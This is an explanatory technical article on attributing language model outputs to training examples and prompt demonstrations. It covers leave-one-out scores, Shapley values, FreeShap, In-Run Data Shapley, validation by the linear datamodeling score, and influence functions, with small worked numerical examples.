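# Attributing Language Model Outputs to Training Examples and Prompt Demonstrations

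## What it means to attribute an output to an example

Data attribution links a model's behaviour to the particular pieces of data behind it. For a language model, these may be training texts or worked examples that a user puts in the prompt. An attribution method gives each example an attribution score for how much it helped or hurt. People use these scores to explain predictions, find wrong labels, choose training data and set prices when several parties pool their data.

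A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, developers set the parameters by making the model predict missing or upcoming words across an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, often with labels, for one task, such as telling favourable film reviews from hostile ones. For in-context learning, the user puts a few demonstrations in the prompt, each a worked input and answer, and the model performs the task on a new input without any change to its parameters. The loss measures how wrong the model's prediction is on a given text, with lower being better. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, and training uses the gradient to reduce the loss in many small steps.

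### What a score depends on

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, write an attribution score as a function of the training example, the test set (which may be a single query) and the whole training set containing the example, so changing any of these can change the score. A sarcastic film review may help a model with sarcastic queries and do nothing for plain ones. It may matter a great deal if it is the only sarcastic review in the training set, but hardly at all if there are five hundred. "This example is harmful" is therefore shorthand for "harmful to these queries, given these other examples". Scores for demonstrations have the same form, with the rest of the prompt in place of the rest of the training set.

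An attribution score also depends on the choice of utility, the quantity whose change the score describes. Wang and colleagues use test accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly. Accuracy on a single query can only be 0 or 1, so it doesn't show effects too small to flip the answer. The loss on the query shows these effects, as does the margin log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

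A positive score usually marks a helpful example and a negative score a harmful one. Because higher accuracy is good and higher loss is bad, a method that works with the loss has to flip a sign to keep "positive" meaning "helpful". Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, read a positive score as a sign that the example reinforces the model's behaviour, which may itself be wrong. When the model gives a false answer, a text that taught it the falsehood scores positive if the utility is the probability of that answer, but negative if the utility is accuracy.

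Most of this literature scores whole examples, which does not show which words in an example were responsible for its influence. Feature attribution instead scores the individual words of the query. The two approaches can be combined. Deng and colleagues describe a method that first computes how much a training example influenced the validation loss, then takes the gradient of that influence with respect to each word of the example to find the words responsible. Other work scores single training words, groups of examples or entire sources of data.

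### Leave-one-out and the duplicate example

The most direct score is leave-one-out. Train on everything, train again without example i, and subtract:

leave-one-out score of i = U(all examples) − U(all examples except i)

where U is the utility. A small invented case shows where this goes wrong. The training set has three examples: A, an exact duplicate A′, and a different example B. Accuracy depends as follows on which of them the model trains on.

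| Examples present | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| A, A′ or both | 0.8 |
| B alone | 0.6 |
| B with A, A′ or both | 0.9 |

With A, A′ and B all present, accuracy is 0.9. Removing only A leaves accuracy at 0.9 because A′ has the same effect, so A scores zero. A′ scores zero for the same reason. Removing only B lowers accuracy to 0.8, so B scores 0.1. Removing both A and A′ lowers accuracy to 0.6. A single copy of A therefore raises accuracy by 0.3, three times as much as B does, even though only B has a nonzero score.

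Each zero is correct, since removing that one example changes nothing. But a zero doesn't mean that the example is worthless, and adding the two zeros doesn't give the value of the pair. Real datasets contain many near-duplicates, and Wang and colleagues point out that an example's leave-one-out score drops sharply once the training set includes a similar example. The problem is worse in large modern datasets, where Deng and colleagues note that a model trained without one example is often indistinguishable from the original, even after averaging over several training runs.

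### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Attributing an output to examples can mean asking how the output would change without a given example, how to divide credit among the examples, or which text supports or resembles the output. These questions can have different answers for the same output.

Retraining can in principle settle the counterfactual question of what would change if training examples were removed. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) build on this question in *TRAK*, where they consider an attribution method useful to the extent that it predicts what the model would do after training on a different subset of the data. In the case above, removing A alone makes no difference, while removing both copies causes a drop of 0.3. Both statements are true, so a counterfactual claim has to specify what is removed and what stays.

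The three examples together raise accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4 to divide among them. Retraining experiments can't determine A's proper share, because either copy alone produces the same gain. Dividing the credit therefore requires choosing a rule, for instance that identical examples get equal shares and that the shares add up to the whole gain. The Shapley value, which averages the gain from adding an example over all possible orders of adding the examples, satisfies both requirements. Leave-one-out fails the second because it assigns only 0.1 of the 0.4.

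Attributing an output to an example can also mean crediting the example for its effect during training. TracIn, a gradient-based method, estimates how much each training step on an example lowered the loss on the query during one actual run, and sums these amounts. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, contrast this credit assignment with influence functions, which aim to estimate a counterfactual. An example may have lowered the loss when the model trained on it and still be dispensable, because the model would have learned the same thing from later examples.

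Support is a relation between texts, so a passage that names Honolulu as Barack Obama's birthplace supports the answer "Hawaii" whether or not the model learned anything from it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) gives direct evidence that supporting texts and influential texts are not the same set. It compares passages that entail a fact with passages picked by TrackStar, a gradient-based method. As models grew and trained on more text, TrackStar's picks included more entailing passages. But even for the largest model, the passages known to entail the fact changed the probability of the target answer much less than TrackStar's picks did. The paper uses "attribution" for entailment and "influence" for the effect on the model, while most of the literature uses "attribution" for the effect.

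### Why exact scores are out of reach

Leave-one-out requires retraining the model once per example, so a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples needs 10,000 further fine-tuning runs, or more if each run has to be repeated to average out random differences in initialisation or data order. A score that considers every combination of examples, such as the Shapley value, requires far more computation because n examples have 2ⁿ subsets. Even 20 examples have more than a million.

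Sampling only some of the subsets reduces the number of training runs, but each sampled subset still requires one. Park and colleagues discuss datamodels, an earlier approach of this kind that fits one weight per example to the results of many retrainings. It predicts well but may need tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models.

FreeShap, the method of Wang and colleagues, works "without fine-tuning" in the sense that it replaces each fine-tuning run with kernel regression, which labels a new input from its measured similarity to the examples in the subset. The method computes all the similarities once, from the pretrained model, and reuses the relevant ones for each subset. It still has to solve a regression for each subset it samples. The resulting scores describe the regression, so they apply to the fine-tuned language model only to the extent that the two behave alike.

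Influence functions instead use derivatives computed around an already trained model. Removing a demonstration requires no retraining, only running the model on a shorter prompt, though the number of possible subsets grows just as fast. All of these methods avoid a new training run for each score, but they still require some computation and an assumption about how well the substitute approximates retraining.

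### The linear datamodeling score

If the scores come from a substitute, someone has to check them against real retraining. The standard check is the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced. For one query it works like this:

1. Compute an attribution score for every training example.
2. Draw m random subsets of the training set, each containing the same fraction α of the examples.
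3. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query.
4. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
5. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and the recorded outputs.

A result of 1 means the scores rank the subsets correctly, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the order is exactly reversed. Researchers report the average over many queries.

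In the duplicate example, changing the subset size moves the correlation between predictions and actual accuracies from the best possible value to the worst. The leave-one-out scores are 0 for A, 0 for A′ and 0.1 for B. With subsets of two examples, the predicted sums are 0 for A with A′ and 0.1 for either copy with B, the actual accuracies are 0.8 and 0.9, and the correlation is 1. With subsets of one example, the predictions are 0, 0 and 0.1, the actual accuracies are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and the correlation is −1. Two published results with different α are therefore not directly comparable.

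The prediction that earned the perfect mark was also far too small. The scores of the three examples sum to 0.1, but their true joint gain is 0.4. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that rank correlation ignores any transformation that preserves order, so it does not measure whether predicted changes have the right magnitude. The linear datamodeling score also tests only sums of per-example scores. It therefore cannot measure a method's ability to predict the joint effect of a group, including the redundancy between duplicates, once the method's output has been reduced to one number per example.

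The check is expensive in its own right. Park and colleagues suggest 100 to 500 trained models for a usable estimate, while the benchmarks in *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, use 50 models, each trained on a random half of the data. Savings of this sort distort the result. Two training runs on the same subset give somewhat different outputs, and this noise pulls the measured correlation towards zero. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the effect for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

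measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of training runs per subset, and λ is the variance from training noise divided by the variance from the choice of subset. They estimated λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier, 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. With one run per subset, those values shrink the correlation by about 53%, 8% and 15%. A low score can therefore result from noisy retraining as well as poor attribution, although noise explains only a modest part of any shortfall for the two language models. Using few subsets introduces a separate bias, which averaging over queries does not remove. Vary and colleagues correct for this bias, and on the image classifier their corrected estimate from 32 subsets was as accurate as the usual estimate from 96.

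### BM25, the baseline that never looks at the model

BM25 is a standard text-search formula that ranks documents by how many words they share with the query, ignoring word order and giving rare words more weight. It doesn't use the language model, so its ranking is the same whichever model produced the answer. That makes it a useful baseline for fact tracing, the task of finding the training texts behind a factual statement. A method that requires a model's gradients is hard to justify for fact tracing if it finds supporting text less well than BM25 does.

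Akyürek and colleagues ran this comparison on mT5, a multilingual language model from Google. They fine-tuned it on sentences that express known facts and kept only the queries it answered correctly after fine-tuning but not before. Each method then ranked a pool of candidates that always included the true supporting sentences. The researchers scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if a true supporting sentence always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. BM25 scored 77.6. TracIn scored 48.6 with checkpoints saved during fine-tuning and 62.4 with checkpoints from pretraining, before the model could answer the queries. If TracIn were detecting when the model learned the facts, it should have scored higher with the fine-tuning checkpoints.

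The real facts favoured BM25 because queries and supporting sentences shared many words, and because the model had probably seen similar sentences in pretraining, which weakens the effect of any one fine-tuning sentence. Akyürek and colleagues therefore repeated the test with invented facts about invented entities, varying the wording to reduce the overlap. TracIn then scored 100 and BM25 87.7. This suggests that gradients carry information about where a model learned a fact, at least when it could have learned the fact only from the fine-tuning data.

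*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best on all three tasks, and simpler baselines were sometimes competitive. The results also depended on how each task was designed.

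## Shapley values for training examples, computed without fine-tuning

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in cooperative game theory in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of joint work among the participants. In data attribution, the participants are training examples and the proceeds are the utility of the model trained on them. Suppose we add the examples one at a time in random order and train a new model from scratch after each addition. An example's Shapley value is the change in utility when it is added, averaged over all possible orders.

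An equivalent formula sorts the orders by how many examples arrive before example i:

Shapley value of i = (1/n) × Σₖ [average of U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S) over all subsets S of k examples that exclude i]

Here n is the number of training examples, and the subset size k runs from 0 to n − 1. Every size gets the same total weight. The leave-one-out score is the average for k = n − 1 alone, where the subset contains every other training example.

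In the duplicate example, where A and A′ are identical and B is different, the six possible orders give these gains in accuracy:

| Order of arrival | Gain from A | Gain from A′ | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A′, B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A, B, A′ | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A′, A, B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A′, B, A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B, A, A′ | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B, A′, A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

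Whichever copy comes first is credited with the 0.3, so each copy's average credit is 0.15. The three scores sum to 0.4, the total gain over a model with no training examples.

### The axioms and the move to data

Four axioms together single out the Shapley value:

- **Null player.** An example that never changes the utility, whichever subset it joins, scores zero.
- **Symmetry.** Two examples that always produce the same gain get the same score.
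- **Linearity.** If the utility is a sum of several utilities, the score is the sum of the scores under each. An example's score for a whole test set is then the sum of its scores for the single queries.
- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to the utility of the full training set minus the utility with no data. The word has nothing to do with computing time.

In 2019, two papers introduced the use of Shapley values for training data. In *Data Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) wanted a fair way to pay people, such as patients, for the data they contribute. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) had profit sharing and compensation after data breaches in mind. They also proposed faster approximations, because the exact calculation often takes exponential time.

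Leave-one-out satisfies null player, symmetry and linearity. It gives zero to an example that never matters, it scores interchangeable examples equally (both copies of A score zero), and its scores add up across utilities. Ghorbani and Zou therefore claimed too much when they wrote that these three conditions determine the Shapley formula up to a constant factor and that leave-one-out violates them. Leave-one-out fails only efficiency, so an axiomatic argument for preferring the Shapley value to it has to defend efficiency.

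Some researchers drop that axiom. The resulting scores, called semivalues, still average an example's gains but weight the subsets differently, as Wang, Mittal and colleagues describe in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024). Beta Shapley is a group of semivalues that put more emphasis on small subsets, as Ding, Zhang and colleagues note in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026). Data Banzhaf weights every subset equally, and its scores vary less when training itself is random. Without the axiom, though, the scores may not add up to the total gain. If the earlier example with duplicates had a third copy of A, the Shapley value would give each copy 0.1, for a total of the 0.3 they provide together. Data Banzhaf would give each copy 0.075, because only a quarter of the subsets contain neither of the other two copies, and 0.075 of the gain would be left unassigned.

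Like other attribution scores, a Shapley value depends on the utility and the rest of the training data. Ghorbani and Zou note that it also depends on the learning algorithm. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) reduces the dependence on the training data by averaging an example's value over many datasets drawn from the same distribution.

The "example" can also be a whole source of data. Ghorbani and Zou scored 22 British health centres on how much their records helped a model predict colon cancer, and Nottingham's score was clearly negative. Age was the strongest predictor in the population as a whole, but in Nottingham the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients didn't differ significantly. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that this explains the negative score. If so, the records could be accurate and still lower the model's performance elsewhere.

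### FreeShap step by step

Suppose we estimate Shapley values by adding 5,000 training examples one at a time, in 200 random orders. Fine-tuning a new model after each addition would take a million runs. FreeShap replaces each run with a small regression. Wang and colleagues designed it for classification tasks, such as classifying film reviews.

1. Turn the task into filling a blank. Add "It was" and a gap to the review, and compare the pretrained model's outputs for "great" and "terrible" in the gap.
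2. For every training and test review, compute how the output would respond to a small change in each parameter. This gives one long gradient per review.
3. Take the dot product of the gradients for every pair of reviews that the regressions will need. The result is the empirical neural tangent kernel, K. A large positive entry means that a parameter change which raises the output on one review also raises it on the other.
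4. Draw a random order of the training examples and bring them in one by one.
5. After each arrival, predict the test labels from the examples present so far, the subset S, using kernel regression: f(x) = K(x,S) K(S,S)⁻¹ Y.
6. Compute the accuracy of these predictions and credit the change since the last step to the newest example.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for many orders and average each example's gains.

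In the regression formula, K(x,S) lists the similarities between the query x and the examples in S, K(S,S) is the matrix of similarities among those examples, and Y holds their labels. Multiplying by the inverse of K(S,S) corrects for overlap, so that ten near-identical reviews don't count as ten independent pieces of evidence. If S contains exact duplicates, K(S,S) has identical rows and therefore no inverse, so an implementation has to merge the duplicates or add a small constant to the diagonal.

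### Two points that disagree

An example with two training points, P (label +1) and N (label −1), shows the whole calculation. Each point has similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other. The query has true label +1, and its similarity is 0.8 to P and 0.3 to N. For simplicity, the utility in this example is the predicted value, so higher is better.

With P alone, the prediction is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. With N alone, it is 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3. With both points, K(S,S)⁻¹Y has entries 2 for P and −2 for N, so the prediction is 0.8 × 2 + 0.3 × (−2) = 1.0.

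| Points present | Prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| P | 0.8 |
| N | −0.3 |
| P and N | 1.0 |

P contributes 0.8 when added first and 1.3 when added after N, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.05. N contributes −0.3 when added first and 0.2 when added after P, so its Shapley value is −0.05. Leave-one-out measures only the effect of removing an example from the full set, which gives values of 1.3 for P and 0.2 for N. Both methods give P a positive value, but N's value is negative under Shapley and positive under leave-one-out.

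N alone pulls the prediction towards the wrong label. With P included, the regression must fit opposite labels to two fairly similar inputs, so it doubles the weight on P and gives N an equally large negative weight. The query resembles P much more than N, so the prediction rises. Deleting N because of its negative Shapley value would therefore lower the prediction from 1.0 to 0.8. The negative score is a correct average over the two orders, but it doesn't describe how deleting N would change this model's prediction.

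If the utility is accuracy, as in FreeShap, a prediction of 0 is a tie and might count as half right. If it does, N has a Shapley value of −0.25. Its leave-one-out score is 0, because P makes the prediction correct with or without N.

### Where the computing time goes

FreeShap can compute the kernel once because each entry depends only on two inputs and the pretrained parameters, not on the other examples in the subset. To get K(S,S) for a new subset S, it selects the matching rows and columns of the full kernel. Fine-tuned parameters depend on every example in the subset, so they would have to be recomputed for each new subset.

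The full table would have a row for each combination of example and class. Wang and colleagues shrink it by computing the kernel for one class's output and reusing it for every class. Building the table takes longer for a larger language model, but the regressions that follow don't use the model and can run on a CPU.

The inverse is harder to reuse, because the inverse of a smaller table is not a piece of the larger inverse. Computing it from scratch takes time proportional to the cube of the subset's size. Blockwise inversion instead updates the previous inverse when an example is added, which takes time proportional to the square. In the two-point case, the old table is the single number 1. Adding N requires one new quantity, 1 − 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the new inverse is 1/0.75 times a table with 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 off it. The update is algebraically exact, so its results can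 differ from those of direct inversion only by rounding error. On 5,000 film reviews, the scores computed with and without blockwise inversion had a correlation of 0.998.

Truncation saves time but introduces some error. Ghorbani and Zou observed that the gain from one more example tends to shrink as the training set grows. Their procedure therefore stops partway through an order once the utility is within a set tolerance of the full-data utility, and assigns every remaining example a gain of zero. FreeShap uses a tolerance of 0.05 in most of its larger experiments.

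Truncation can undervalue examples that add a little to an already good model. In the duplicate example, a tolerance of 0.15 would stop each order as soon as a copy of A had raised accuracy to 0.8. B would then be credited only when it came first, so its score would fall from 0.1 to 0.033, while both copies of A would keep their 0.15. Wang and colleagues suspect that FreeShap did less well at choosing what to remove from a large training set because truncation bases the scores mostly on small subsets.

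Truncation also meant that, with larger training sets, FreeShap could finish sooner on Llama 2, a Meta model with billions of parameters, than on the much smaller BERT. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Llama 2's better internal representations, which let the regression reach good accuracy with fewer examples and so stop earlier.

### When a kernel can stand in for fine-tuning

The case for replacing fine-tuning with kernel regression rests on a theory of how neural networks change during training. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions for "kernel behaviour". In each training step, the change in the output must be close to the gradient multiplied by the change in the parameters, and the gradients must stay close to their values before fine-tuning. When both conditions hold, kernel regression with the right kernel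 for the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates) is equivalent to training the network.

The original version of this theory covers very wide networks that start from random parameters, while fine-tuning starts from pretrained ones. Malladi and colleagues therefore needed a different argument, which depends on the prompt. A prompt such as "It was ___" makes sentiment classification resemble the fill-in-the-blank task of pretraining. If the pretrained model can nearly solve the task already, training changes its parameters only slightly, so the gradients should also change little. Their proof assumes that a suitable prompt would let an infinitely wide pretrained model solve the task perfectly.

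Without a prompt, the usual approach is to add a new output layer with random starting values. This layer predicts poorly at first, no matter how wide the rest of the model is, so the assumption fails. Malladi and colleagues found results consistent with this explanation in experiments on 14 language tasks. The kernel did well only with a meaningful prompt, and it could then often describe the course of fine-tuning.

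FreeShap uses prompts throughout, which favours the kernel approximation. The approximation is less reliable when the task is unlike anything in pretraining, or when training continues long enough to change the gradients substantially, because the real model may then learn features that a fixed kernel cannot represent.

The choice of optimiser is another weak point, because the standard kernel matches stochastic gradient descent (SGD) but most language models are trained with Adam. SGD takes each step in proportion to the gradient of a small batch of examples, while Adam rescales the step for each parameter using a running record of past gradients. Malladi and colleagues derived a separate kernel for the early stage of training with Adam. This kernel uses only the signs of the gradients. They also cite concurrent work that found no kernel able to describe late training with Adam when batches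 are large.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their comparison models with Adam but used the standard SGD kernel in FreeShap. They had compared it with a kernel that is in theory better suited to Adam, using four datasets and one random seed. Scores from the SGD kernel agreed better overall with scores from real fine-tuning, which gives their choice some experimental support.

On training sets of 1 to 1,000 examples, the test performance curves of kernel regression and fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.97. This is a fairly weak check on attribution, because both curves rise with more data and would correlate even if the two methods relied on different examples. The Shapley scores from the two methods agree less closely than the curves do.

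### In-Run Data Shapley

FreeShap estimates how well a substitute learner would perform when trained on each of many subsets of the data. In-Run Data Shapley, by Wang, Mittal and colleagues, avoids these evaluations by redefining the utility. It follows one actual training run and divides the progress made at each step among the training examples.

At step t, the model has parameters w and trains on a small batch of examples. The method defines a game for this step, in which the value of a subset of the batch is the change in loss on a chosen query if only that subset contributed to the update. Each example in the batch gets a Shapley value for this game. Its total score is the sum of these values over all the steps in which it took part, and adding them is justified because Shapley values are linear.

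A batch of 64 examples still has 2⁶⁴ subsets, so the method needs a shortcut. Because a single training step is small, a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its derivatives at one point, gives a close estimate of the change in loss. To first order, the Shapley value has a simple form:

contribution of example z at step t = η × (gradient of the query's loss) · (gradient of z's loss)

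Here η is the learning rate. The contribution is positive when the gradient update from z would also lower the loss on the query. Wang, Mittal and colleagues define utility as the change in loss, which makes the values of helpful examples negative, so the formula above reverses their sign. The sum of these contributions equals an idealised version of TracIn that uses every training step, so this older gradient score is a Shapley value for a particular choice of utility.

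To account for the other examples in the batch, the second-order version subtracts (η²/2) × gᵀHG, where g is the gradient of z, G is the sum of all the gradients in the batch, and H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the query's loss. When a batch contains many copies of the same text, this term is large and reduces the credit for each copy. On GPT-2, the first-order approximation was generally within 10% of the true change in loss, and the second-order one within 4%.

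The ghost dot-product avoids computing a separate gradient for every example, which would slow training badly. In a simple layer of the network, the gradient for one example is a table formed by multiplying every entry of the layer's input by every entry of an error signal from the layer's output. The dot product of two such tables equals the dot product of the two inputs times the dot product of the two error signals. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a dot product of tables with a million entries with two dot products of vectors with 1,000 entries. Ordinary training already computes the inputs and error signals. The first-order method ran at nearly the speed of normal training, and the second-order method took about twice as long.

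### A different target

Shapley values from retraining measure an example's average contribution to the models a learning procedure produces. A deployed model's behaviour also depends on its random starting point and the order of its training data, so these averages aren't specific to that model. In-Run Data Shapley holds both factors constant and scores each example's contribution to that one model. Wang, Mittal and colleagues consider these scores more useful in most practical cases, and retraining better for questions about the learning procedure in general.

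Fixing the run also limits the counterfactual. Each small game starts from the parameters that the full training set had produced by that step. The method therefore does not measure how training would have gone if an example had been missing from the beginning, since every later step would then have started from different parameters. If example A appears early in training and an exact duplicate, A′, appears much later, A may receive most of the credit because the model has little left to learn from A′. Retraining-based Shapley values with random data order would give the copies equal scores. Symmetry still holds within each in-run game, but examples in different batches are not interchangeable.

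Tracking contributions during training shows when an example helped, which a score computed from the finished model alone cannot do. Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on the Pile, a large public collection of text, after removing the copyrighted parts, and scored the training texts for a mathematical query. General web pages contributed positively in the first few steps, then negatively, and finally settled near zero. Scientific papers from arXiv received a share of the credit far above their share of the data.

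In another experiment, they rewrote training texts to varying degrees and checked how highly each method ranked the original among about 320,000 candidate sources for the rewritten version. For a heavy paraphrase, BM25 did best, with an average rank of 1.6 against 32 for second-order In-Run Data Shapley. For a new story that shared only the topic, the in-run method ranked the original 142nd, influence functions 292nd, and BM25 20,917th. They conclude that copyright holders may deserve a share of the proceeds even when an output shares no wording with their work. The ranks show that gradients capture topical similarity beyond shared words. But they did not retrain the model without the original texts, so the experiment does not show whether the loss on those stories would have been noticeably higher.

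About 16% of the texts in a sample of the Pile had negative second-order values. Retraining without those texts reached a target loss in around 25% fewer steps. Removing texts identified by influence functions also sped up training, but by slightly less.

The method needs its queries before training starts, so it can't be used to explain an unexpected output after deployment. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) lists this requirement among the method's key limitations and mentions cases where the validation data is determined only after training. One way around the requirement is to save intermediate versions of the model and compute approximate scores from them later.

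Like FreeShap, In-Run Data Shapley has difficulty with Adam, because its simple formula holds only for SGD. Wang, Mittal and colleagues used SGD as a proxy for Adam and reported that this worked in practice. Ding and colleagues dispute this. They computed Shapley values by retraining with each optimiser and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets. Random differences between training runs also lower this correlation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser.

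They then derived a version for Adam that replaces the example's plain gradient with the update Adam would make, holding the optimiser's record of past gradients fixed. Its scores correlate above 0.99 with the directly measured contributions. For the SGD-based scores, they report a correlation of 0.11 in one place and 0.74 in another, so the size of the proxy's error is unclear. In their own test with rewritten texts, the SGD version ranked the source at 166 even when the query repeated part of it word for word, while the Adam version ranked it at 3.4. In the original paper, the SGD version had ranked the source at 1 for the same kind of query. Results for one training setup are therefore poor evidence about another.

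### From labels to generated text

Wang and colleagues ran FreeShap on Llama 2, but only on classification tasks, where the model fills one gap with one of a few words. They left text generation for future work. In generated text, each word depends on the words before it, and the model chooses each word piece from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. With 5,000 examples, the full kernel table has 10,000 rows for two classes, but would have 250 million for a single position with a vocabulary of 50,000. Using one kernel for all outputs shrinks the table, but the evidence for that shortcut comes from tasks with two or three labels.

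The utility is also harder to choose. Accuracy makes sense for a label, but a free-form answer can be fluent, partly true and badly organised at once. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) trains a separate model to output Shapley values in a single pass, but its experiments cover only supervised tasks. It lists the compute needed to retrain large generative models and the difficulty of choosing a reasonable utility as the obstacles to extending the method beyond those tasks.

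In-Run Data Shapley uses the loss on a given text as its utility and requires no retraining. It can therefore score training texts for a generated passage if a user supplies that passage as the query. However, the loss doesn't measure whether the passage is true or useful.

Other work applies Shapley values to stages after pretraining. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) reviews several such methods. One transfers values computed with simpler models to the fine-tuning of a large one, and another, SHED, refines datasets for instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Like FreeShap's kernel, values borrowed from a simpler model save time, but in both cases the two learners may benefit from different examples. *TokenShapley* (2025) scores the individual tokens, or word pieces, in a model's context rather than its training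 data. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) is about auditing data for alignment and evaluation.

### Do the axioms make a score a good explanation?

Supporters of Shapley values often cite the axioms as the reason to trust them. The best-known criticism of this argument comes from research on input features, such as the words of a query or the columns of a table. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that the values depend on how one defines a model's output when some features are missing, and that the axioms don't correspond to what people want from an explanation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, methods whose scores are linear and add up to the model's output can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the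 model would behave if an input changed.

Neither paper is about training examples, and part of the criticism doesn't apply to them. A model can't process a table with a missing feature value, so someone has to make one up, but leaving an example out of training doesn't require making anything up.

An example's Shapley value still doesn't determine how accuracy would change if that example were removed. In the duplicate example, the scores for A, A′ and B are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.1. A different training set would have the same scores if the three examples contributed independently, adding exactly those amounts to accuracy in every subset. Removing A from the full set lowers accuracy by 0.15 in that case, but has no effect in the duplicate example. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell the two cases apart, because three numbers can't represent the accuracy on all eight subsets. The axioms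 only determine how to compress those accuracies into scores.

Weighting all subset sizes equally adds to the problem. In a training set of 5,000, half of an example's score comes from models trained on fewer than 2,500 examples. Nobody intends to deploy those models. An example that teaches the basic task can therefore score highly even if the full dataset makes it redundant.

Wang and colleagues see the small subsets as an advantage. They suggest that relevant examples have more effect when there is less competing data, which would explain why the top examples from FreeShap looked closer in meaning to the query than those from other methods. Leave-one-out misses such examples when the training set contains others like them, because removing just one changes little. An average over small subsets may therefore be more useful for learning what kind of text supports a prediction than leave-one-out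 scores that are mostly zero.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues defend the axioms by arguing that they settle which framework to use, whereas influence functions and datamodels lack an equally clear foundation. This argument is most persuasive when the aim is to divide something, such as a payment among several parties. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the payment, and symmetry requires equal contributions to earn equal amounts. A developer who wants to know whether deleting a text would change an answer doesn't need shares that add up. For that question, the leave-one-out score is the relevant quantity, even when it is zero.

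Even for payment, the axioms don't determine what counts as a player. Suppose one company owns A and another owns A′. If each example is a player, each company receives 0.15. If the second company then submits another copy of its text, each of the three copies is valued at 0.1, so the second company receives 0.2 and the first receives 0.1. Treating each company's data as a single player, which Ghorbani and Zou allow, restores the equal split.

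## Influence functions and cheaper gradient scores

An influence function estimates a leave-one-out score without retraining. It measures how the trained parameters shift when one training example's weight changes slightly, then extrapolates linearly to a weight of zero.

The method comes from robust statistics, which studies how estimates behave when some of the data are wrong. In 1974 Frank Hampel described how an estimate changes when any chosen value is given a little extra weight. For a mean, the change grows without limit as the value moves away from the rest of the data, while for a median it stays bounded. Dennis Cook and others used similar measures to find the data points that most affected a fitted regression. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the method to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They note that the earlier problems were small,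 citing one with 24 data points and 10 parameters.

### From a small change in weight to a score

Suppose training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss over n examples. At those parameters, let g be the gradient of the loss on a training example z, q the gradient of the loss on the query, and H the Hessian of the average training loss. The derivation has five steps:

1. At a minimum, the gradient of the average training loss is zero.
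2. Give z a small extra weight ε. The minimum moves by some amount Δ, and at the new minimum the gradient of the average loss plus ε times the gradient of z's loss must again be zero.
3. For a small move, the gradient of the average loss goes from zero to about HΔ. So HΔ + εg ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g.
4. Every example starts with weight 1/n. Removing z therefore means setting ε to −1/n, and the parameters move by about (1/n)H⁻¹g.
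5. A small move Δ changes the query's loss by about q · Δ.

Putting the last two steps together gives the estimated rise in the query's loss when z goes:

influence score of z = (1/n) × qᵀH⁻¹g

A positive score marks a helpful example, since the loss would rise without it. Koh and Liang instead give the derivative of the loss as an example gains weight, −qᵀH⁻¹g, which is negative for helpful examples. Many later papers flip the sign, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence*, and drop the factor 1/n because it is the same for every example. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) also makes helpful examples positive, but it computes the loss against the model's predicted label, so a positive score there means that the example supports the prediction, even if the prediction is wrong.

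Without H⁻¹, the score would be a plain dot product of two gradients. The inverse Hessian adjusts for how strongly the training data as a whole constrain each parameter. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the average loss has curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The query's gradient is (1, 1), example A's is (10, 0) and example B's is (0, 2). The dot products are 10 for A and 2 for B. Dividing by the curvatures gives 0.1 for A and 2 for B, which reverses the order because A's larger gradient is along the more tightly constrained parameter.

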